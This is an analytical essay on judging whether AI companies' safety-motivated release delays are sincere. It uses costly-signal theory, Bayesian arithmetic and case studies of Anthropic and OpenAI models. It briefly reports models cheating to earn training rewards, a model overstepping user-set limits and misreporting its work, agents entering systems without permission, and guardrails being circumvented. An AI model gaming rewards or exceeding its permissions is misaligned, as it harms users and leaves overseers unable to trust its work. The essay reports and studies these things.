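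Vaughan doesn't think a mistake excuses everyone. She writes that people must answer for the harm they cause, but that punishing them leaves the next person in the job under the same pressures. In *The Challenger Launch Decision*, Vaughan (2015) sees a similar process behind the loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003.

### The Ford Pinto memo

Vaughan suspects that calculated wrongdoing is rarer than people think. She cites a review of 17 cases of misconduct by public bodies, only two of which showed a careful weighing of costs and benefits. The most famous counterexample is the Ford Pinto, a small 1970s car whose fuel tank could catch fire in a rear-end collision.

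In the popular account, Ford's executives calculated that deaths and injuries from car fires would cost less than preventing them. A company memo valued 180 deaths at $200,000 each, 180 burn injuries at $67,000 each and 2,100 burned vehicles at $700 each, a total of $49.5 million. An $11 safety improvement to 12.5 million vehicles would have cost $137.5 million. A teaching case from the Australian business school AGSM presents these figures and concludes that Ford decided on this basis not to modify the Pinto.

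The law professor Gary Schwartz rebutted this story in 1991. As WardsAuto recounts, he found that the memo was about American vehicles in general and about fires after rollovers, not rear-end crashes. Ford had written it for federal regulators, who also put a dollar value on human life. The memo's figures support his reading because they include 1.5 million light trucks, and the Pinto was a car. Even so, in 1998 Vaughan described the memo as a calculation about redesigning the Pinto, though she thought the executives might have seen it as normal business.

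Lee and Ermann (1999), in *Pinto 'madness' as a flawed landmark narrative*, argue that nobody at Ford ever made a "decision" to sell an unsafe car. They attribute the Pinto to the routine work of separate departments. This explanation doesn't make the car safe or Ford blameless. Three young women burned to death in a Pinto in Indiana in 1978. Ford was acquitted of a crime in that case, but it could still have been careless about the fuel tank.

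Putting a price on lives isn't corrupt in itself, because anyone who decides how much to spend on a safeguard has to compare its cost with the harm it prevents. The memo would have been evidence of corruption if Ford had known the improvement cost $3 but told the regulators it cost $11.

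## Evidence of what moved a decision

People who want to know why an AI company held back a model can't question everyone involved, as the Challenger commission could. They usually have a press release, a few interviews and perhaps an unnamed employee's account. They can still learn something from this evidence by asking how likely it would be if the company's stated reason were false.

### Cheap talk and costly signals

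Game theorists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker gives up nothing by making it and isn't bound by it. "Safety is our highest priority" is an example. Companies will say this whether or not they mean it, so an outsider learns almost nothing from hearing it.

A costly signal is an act that an insincere company would find too expensive to imitate. If delaying a launch for a month would cost a sincere company and an insincere one $10 million each, the delay helps an outsider tell them apart only if the insincere company would be less willing to accept the loss.

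Imbrie, Daniels and Toner (2023) apply this idea to AI in CSET's *Decoding Intentions*, a report from a research centre at Georgetown University. They define costly signals a little differently, as statements or actions for which the sender will pay a political, reputational or financial price if it backs down. CSET lists four kinds:

- A company ties its hands when it makes a public promise that would be embarrassing to break.
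- It sinks costs when it pays at the start, for example by building a testing facility.
- It takes on instalment costs when it commits to paying later, for example through years of verification.
- It pays reducible costs up front but can recover them over time, as with research that makes models easier to interpret.

A company can undo a commitment meant to bind it. Anthropic's pledge to pause was public and specific, and the company still replaced it after two and a half years. This damaged its reputation, but evidently not more than it could bear.

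*Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) is about how developers show good intentions. It covers "fakeability", or how easily a developer can send a signal without doing what the signal stands for. It also covers how a signal's meaning can change when people have perverse incentives to send it. If recruits and journalists begin to reward companies for delaying launches, insincere companies will start delaying them too.

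### The inference in numbers

Suppose an outsider has no idea whether a company is sincere about safety and puts the chance at 50 per cent. The company then delays a launch, saying that it needs more time for tests. The outsider thinks a sincere company would do this with probability 0.6 and an insincere one with probability 0.2. By Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, the chance that the company is sincere is now

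(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.75.

A sincere company is three times as likely as an insincere one to have delayed, and that ratio measures the strength of the evidence. A sceptic who put the chance of sincerity at 10 per cent before the delay would raise it only to 25 per cent. People who accept the same ratio can therefore still disagree about whether the company is sincere, because they started from different estimates.

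Now suppose the company was also short of computers and might have had to delay anyway. If an insincere company would then delay with probability 0.5, and a sincere one still with 0.6, the result is

(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 0.55.

This calculation is slightly unfair to the company, because a shortage would also delay some sincere companies. If the shortage delayed three-eighths of all companies that would otherwise have launched, the two probabilities would be 0.75 and 0.5, and the answer would be 60 per cent. Either way, the delay is now weak evidence of sincerity, though the company may be just as sincere as before.

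Praise for delays has a similar effect. If praise led insincere companies to delay 40 per cent of the time instead of 20, a delay would raise the original 50 per cent to only 60.

Anyone who treats a delay as evidence of a company's sincerity must also treat a launch on schedule as evidence against it. In the original example, a sincere company launches with probability 0.4 and an insincere one with probability 0.8, so a launch lowers the chance that the company is sincere to 33 per cent.

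Two independent delays would raise the chance from 50 to 90 per cent. But a delay and the chief executive's essay about it are nearly the same piece of evidence, so an outsider who counts them separately will become too confident.

### Seven tests

The hard part is estimating what an insincere company would have done. Seven questions can help.

| Test | Answer that favours sincerity | How it can mislead |
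| --- | --- | --- |
| Did the company write its rule before it came under pressure? | The rule is older than the launch plan | An old rule may be too vague to forbid anything, and an honest company sometimes has to correct one |
| Has the rule ever stopped something profitable? | The company gave up money it expected to earn | The product may have been weak anyway, while a careful company may fix problems so early that it never has to stop |
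| Did the company move a threshold after a model crossed it? | No | New evidence can show that a threshold was too strict, and a company can also move one just before a model crosses it |
| Does the company publish evidence against itself? | Yes, including results that hurt sales | Frightening results can advertise a powerful model, and a company that tests little has little to publish |
| Could safety staff veto the release? | Yes, and they have used the power | Managers may appoint people who never refuse, while staff without a veto may have great influence |
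| Would the company accept the same reasoning from a rival? | It has done so in public | The rival's situation may differ, and companies criticise each other for commercial reasons |
| Who bears the loss if the decision is wrong? | The people who made it | People also take foolish risks with their own money |

All three decisions below were to hold a model back, which makes the last test easy to pass. An unnecessary delay loses the company sales, while an unsafe launch may harm people outside it. Companies also have an obvious reason to describe the delay of a disappointing product as a safety measure, and few reasons to disguise a safety delay as a product problem.

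### Claude in 2022

Anthropic had an early version of Claude in 2022, before OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November, but did not release it until March 2023, according to NDTV. In their CSET report, Imbrie, Daniels and Toner treated this delay as a costly signal, arguing that Anthropic had given up revenue to avoid the kind of frantic corner-cutting that ChatGPT seemed to provoke. They classed the lost revenue as an instalment cost. Toner was on OpenAI's board at the time, so she had no obvious reason to favour a competitor.

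Anthropic's explanation for holding Claude back has changed in emphasis over the years. In March 2023, Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) said the company had put safety research ahead of public deployment, and was now deploying Claude because the gap between it and publicly available models had narrowed. That July, Roose (2023) reported in *Anthropic's Claude Is Competing With ChatGPT. Even Its Builders Fear AI* that employees had feared misuse. Amodei later stressed that he had wanted to avoid starting a race.

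These reasons are compatible, but they imply different conditions for release. A company worried about misuse would release the model once it had better safeguards, while a company worried about starting a race would release it once somebody else had started one, which is roughly what Anthropic did.

The same timing also fits a company that waited for ChatGPT to prove that people wanted chatbots. Tom Brown, one of Anthropic's founders, recalled in a 2025 interview that the founders didn't know at first whether they would make a product. InfoCaptor's *Anthropic Co-founder*, which includes a transcript, summarises him as saying that the company hesitated to launch products until ChatGPT succeeded. Y Combinator's summary of the interview, *Anthropic Co-founder* (2025), gives two reasons for holding Claude back: uncertainty about its effect on society, and underdeveloped infrastructure for serving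 users. The second reason is the computing shortage in the example above, which would have prevented a ChatGPT-sized launch but not a small one with a waiting list.

Anthropic may also have needed money. A commenter in the forum discussion *Anthropic core views on AI safety* recalled that Claude's first limited deployment came about two months after the collapse of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that had invested $500 million in the company, and about a month before an investment by Google. A need for money would help explain when Anthropic released Claude, but not why it had waited. FTX also collapsed in the same month that ChatGPT appeared, so it's impossible to tell from the timing which event mattered more.

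Anthropic's delay in releasing Claude probably cost it billions of dollars, according to *Inside Anthropic*, Perrigo's TIME profile (2024). In Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* (2026), Amodei calls the delay "very commercially expensive" and says it lost Anthropic the lead in consumer AI. But how strongly the delay shows sincerity depends on how much Anthropic expected to lose in 2022, when hardly anyone foresaw how popular ChatGPT would be. Still, Perrigo writes that Amodei knew a release could bring fame and fortune, so the expected loss wasn't trivial for a start-up of about 50 people.

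Publicity is a poor explanation for the original decision to delay. A company that wanted credit for its restraint would have announced it at the time, but Anthropic seems to have given its first public account only in March 2023. The company did benefit from the story later. Perrigo found that many people concerned about AI safety saw the delay as a sign of commitment, and Roose thought Anthropic's caution had helped its image and its influence with lawmakers.

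The case is weaker on tests that require a written record. Anthropic had no published rule in 2022, and in March 2023 it was still planning to make public commitments. It published no test results showing why Claude was too dangerous to release. By Perrigo's account, Amodei made the decision himself, and it is unclear whether his safety staff could have stopped him from launching. Asking whether Anthropic would have accepted the same reasoning from OpenAI doesn't help much, because a delay by OpenAI would also have benefited Anthropic commercially.

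If Anthropic had an informal rule against releasing models more capable than those already public, it had dropped that rule by March 2024, when it released Claude 3, by some measures the most capable model then available. Amodei describes the original delay as a one-time opportunity, arguing that waiting no longer gained any time once the race had begun. His explanation is consistent, but a company that wanted to compete would say the same. He told Perrigo that he suspected he had been right but that it was "not totally clear-cut", which is more candid than most corporate accounts of a sacrifice. The concern was probably real, but the delay is weaker evidence of it than the billions in lost revenue suggest.

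### Claude Mythos Preview

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic published a 244-page report on Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not intend to release to the public. The University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap* says Anthropic considered a broad release irresponsible because of the model's hacking abilities. Anthropic gave selected technology partners access through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that defenders could prepare before attackers had similar models. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that the model scored 83.1 per cent on CyberGym, a test of exploiting real software flaws, compared with 66.6 per cent for Anthropic's earlier Opus 4.6.

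AllMind AI's *Sam Altman throws shade at Anthropic’s cyber model, Mythos* reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI called this "fear-based marketing" and suggested that it served to keep AI in the hands of a small elite. The publicity explanation is stronger here than for 2022, because Anthropic announced its restraint immediately and at length. Calling a model too dangerous to sell also implies that it is very good. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, has argued more generally that Anthropic used a "veneer of safety" to market itself (AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*).

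However, some of the company's investors seem to have disliked its warnings. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) cites a report that they wanted Amodei to talk less about doom, though another investor found the warnings credible. Investors would normally welcome warnings that worked as advertising, particularly before a share sale. But they may have objected only to his talk of human extinction, not to warnings that made a product sound powerful.

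Limited computing capacity is another possible reason for the restricted release. Anthropic was short of computers for much of 2026, and a small group of large customers is much easier to serve than the whole public. The restriction would have helped the company even if it didn't care about hackers.

Anthropic's next step helps to separate these explanations. Two months later it released Fable 5 to the public, and Dianne Na Penn, a head of product management, attributed the timing to "feeling more confident with our safety guardrails in place" (Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026)). The delay fits either explanation, because Anthropic could also have added computers in those two months. The guardrails are better evidence for the stated reason. They send risky requests in biology and cybersecurity to an older, weaker model, which makes the product worse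 for some paying customers. A company that lacked only computers would have had no reason to do that, since it could have rationed access with a high price or a cap on use. Amazon's researchers got around the guardrails within days, which casts doubt on whether Anthropic's confidence was justified but not on whether it was sincere.

Altman's objection also looks weaker after September, when OpenAI limited the most advanced hacking functions of GPT-6 Astra to a small group of testers. OpenAI had found that it needed the kind of restriction its chief executive had mocked. It seems more likely that the two rivals had the same real problem than that both were advertising.

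Anthropic seems to have based the decision on judgement rather than on a numerical limit fixed beforehand, so it had no threshold to move. The 244-page report is weaker evidence of disclosure against the company's interest than its length suggests, because much of what was alarming about the model was also flattering. Anthropic's disclosure at the end of August was less flattering and unlikely to help it sell a model. The company said it had flagged more than 10 per cent of its production training environments, the simulated tasks in which its models learn, for configuration errors or for letting a model earn rewards by cheating, according to The Signal (2026).

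In February 2025, days before the launch of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, senior members of Anthropic's safety team messaged Amodei because they feared that, without the right safeguards, the model could help someone make bioweapons (Bloomberg Businessweek). Direct access to the chief executive is valuable, but it does not give safety staff a veto. If restricting Mythos Preview was a mistake, Anthropic lost two months of sales, and organisations outside Glasswing lost two months of using the model for defence.

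### GPT-6.1 Astra

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within the limits users had set and reporting what work it had done, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Jain described a trade-off between staying within those limits and "avoiding laziness", which means continuing to work when a task gets difficult. GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than earlier models.

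Product quality and safety are hard to separate here. If a customer asks an AI agent to tidy a database and finds that it has also changed the passwords, the customer has both a safety problem and a bad product. OpenAI might therefore have held the model back even if it cared only about sales. But customers would have noticed the model's greater persistence on the first day and its overstepping perhaps only weeks later, so the company gave up something it could have sold.

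The delay probably had a modest commercial cost because OpenAI had plenty of other new models to sell. It had launched GPT-6 Astra less than four weeks earlier, and Sol and Luna on September 22. The cost also depends on how long the delay lasts. NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) describes a postponement, which costs much less than cancelling the model.

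NPR notes that the announcement was also convenient, because it came a day before AI executives met President Trump and Altman was due to address OpenAI's developer conference. But The Wall Street Journal reported the decision first, and if its reporters found the story themselves, OpenAI didn't choose the day. The timing looks more like public relations if OpenAI gave them the story. Either way, the timing doesn't show why the company made the decision.

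A planned share sale gives a company a selfish reason for caution, because a new model breaking into a customer's systems just before the sale would badly alarm investors. Axios reported in August that OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares. OpenAI also needed to keep its researchers. Several leading safety and ethics staff had recently left, and Andrew Freedman of Fathom thought more would have left if the company had not paused some of its work that month. He still considered the pause a legitimate effort to avoid releasing misaligned models.

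An insincere company might well have held the model back too, given so many reasons to wait. If a sincere company would have done so with probability 0.8 and an insincere one with probability 0.5, the decision raises the probability that the company is sincere from 50 per cent to about 62 per cent.

OpenAI could make its decision easier to check by publishing the limit it held the model to, along with the test results. It was rewriting its safety framework at the time and gave no figures for how often the model overstepped, so outsiders can't tell whether the limit existed before the test or has changed since. If both were published, everyone could see whether OpenAI later relaxed the limit to release the model. OpenAI still deserves credit for admitting the fault, since the admission might reasonably make customers wonder about the models already on sale.

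NPR attributes the delay to concerns that OpenAI's researchers had raised. Executives may simply have agreed with them this time, and OpenAI's framework lets executives reject the safety group's advice. The company has not been consistent in accepting a rival's reasoning. Altman dismissed Anthropic's caution in April, but in September he endorsed Amodei's call for a slowdown. He may have learned from the Hugging Face break-in, which happened in between. OpenAI bears most of the loss from an unnecessary delay, while much of the loss from a mistaken release would have fallen on its customers and on strangers whose systems an agent entered without permission.

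### Documents and testimony

Internal documents can show what decision-makers told one another at the time, which outsiders can only partly infer from a company's actions. On October 1, 2022, Altman emailed OpenAI's board about releasing a language model roughly as capable as GPT-3 that people could run on their own computers. The email became public through Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI, and Willison (2026) reproduces it. Altman wanted to act "before Stability [AI] or someone else does". He thought such a release would discourage others from releasing similar models and make it "harder for new efforts to get funded".

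Without the email, an outsider would probably have seen a free model as an act of generosity. Altman wrote it privately to people whose support he needed, more than three years before it came out in court, and had nothing to gain by making his reasons sound worse than they were. The email also shows that OpenAI was already trying to get ahead of competitors in the autumn when Anthropic was holding Claude back to avoid starting a race.

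One email can't establish a whole motive. Lawyers choose the most damaging of many thousands of documents, and Altman may have given other reasons at the board meeting he mentioned. OpenAI also didn't carry out the plan at the time, and it published no new open-weight language model until August 2025. The email is therefore evidence of an intention, and other documents would be needed to explain why the company dropped the plan.

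Lying under oath is riskier than lying in an interview because the witness can go to prison. Lawyers can also confront the witness with documents. But people can honestly misremember their motives, and motivated reasoning makes this worse. Robert Lund of Thiokol took several days to notice that he had been asking for proof that the shuttle wasn't ready. If investigators had questioned him the morning after the decision, he could have sincerely sworn that he had weighed the evidence as usual.

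The most revealing document would be a plan executives wrote before a test, stating what they would do if the model failed. A draft launch announcement dated before the test results could be nearly as useful, especially if it already described the model as safe.

### People who leave and people who talk anonymously

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, publicly warned that AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade". CBS News reports that he also accused the leading companies of doing too little about the risk. He had just left Anthropic, reportedly before his shares had vested. If so, he gave up those shares by resigning, which is good evidence that he believes what he says.

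Coxon's warning is much weaker evidence about his employers' motives, because it would be just as justified if executives sincerely thought they were doing enough and were wrong. A resignation is better evidence about a particular decision when the person took part in it and describes what happened. Jan Leike's complaint about OpenAI's priorities when he left in 2024 was closer to this, though he didn't tie it to one launch.

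The number of resignations is meaningful only when compared with how many people normally leave. If a company has 50 safety staff and a tenth of them leave in an ordinary year, five departures in a year is no more than usual. The people who stay also have views, but newspapers rarely report decisions to stay.

Anonymous employees can describe meetings that left no written record while the information still matters. But readers can't judge what the source saw, or whether the source has a grudge or a competing project. Several sources help only if they know things independently. Eight people who heard about a meeting from the same manager amount to one source. Such accounts are most useful for facts that someone could later check, such as whether executives set a launch date before the tests began. They are less useful for motives, because an employee who reports that the chief executive "only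 cares about revenue" is usually guessing.

### Audits and kept promises

An outside auditor can establish whether a danger was real, whether the safeguards worked and whether a company's published results match its records. These checks can expose a false explanation. For example, OpenAI's stated reason for delaying GPT-6.1 Astra would be hard to believe if its test logs showed that the model overstepped no more often than the one already on sale. If an auditor confirms the problem, the company had a good reason to wait, but its executives could still have waited for another reason. To find out why they waited, the auditor would also need drafts, the dates on which managers changed the test plan, and meeting minutes, which companies are less willing to share than models.

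Researchers can also count how often companies keep their promises. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) examined 16 companies that had signed eight commitments to the Biden administration in 2023 and 2024, on topics such as testing, security and public reporting. They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence in what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored all 480 company-indicator pairs, then settled their disagreements with the rest of the team.

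| Company | Share of indicators met |
| --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 83.3% |
| Anthropic | 80.0% |
| Google | 76.7% |
| Microsoft | 73.3% |
| Amazon, Meta | 66.7% each |
| Average of all 16 | 53.3% |
| Apple (lowest) | 13.3% |

The two scorers at first agreed on 75.6 per cent of the combinations, compared with the roughly 50 per cent expected if both had guessed at random. Wang and colleagues blame much of the disagreement on vague wording, such as the companies' promise to protect children without specifying how. Meta got the point for working with child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

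The companies did worst on protecting model weights from theft. The paper gives their average score as both 17 per cent and 22.9 per cent, but only 17 per cent fits its other figures. Eleven companies scored zero and the three best scored two-thirds each. For the average to reach 22.9 per cent, the remaining two would have needed to score higher than the best three.

A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, not that the company broke its promise. Most of the commitments didn't require companies to publish anything, and a company with excellent security may have good reason not to describe it. A company that publishes more can therefore outscore one that is more careful. High scores can also mislead. The highest average, 92.2 per cent, was for labelling AI-generated sound and images, but half the companies didn't make models that produce either, so they met the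 promise without having to label anything.

Even a perfect count of kept promises would reveal little about motive, because companies keep some promises for profit. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, but they also do this to sell the models. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report what they did to meet each commitment, partly to clarify whether they would have acted the same way without it. If they would have, keeping the commitment isn't evidence of sincerity.

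One indicator comes close to measuring whether safety staff could veto a release. To earn the point for empowering its trust and safety team, a company had to identify the team and document that the team had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks. Only Google and Inflection, a smaller chatbot developer, did so. OpenAI, which had the highest total score, did not earn this point.
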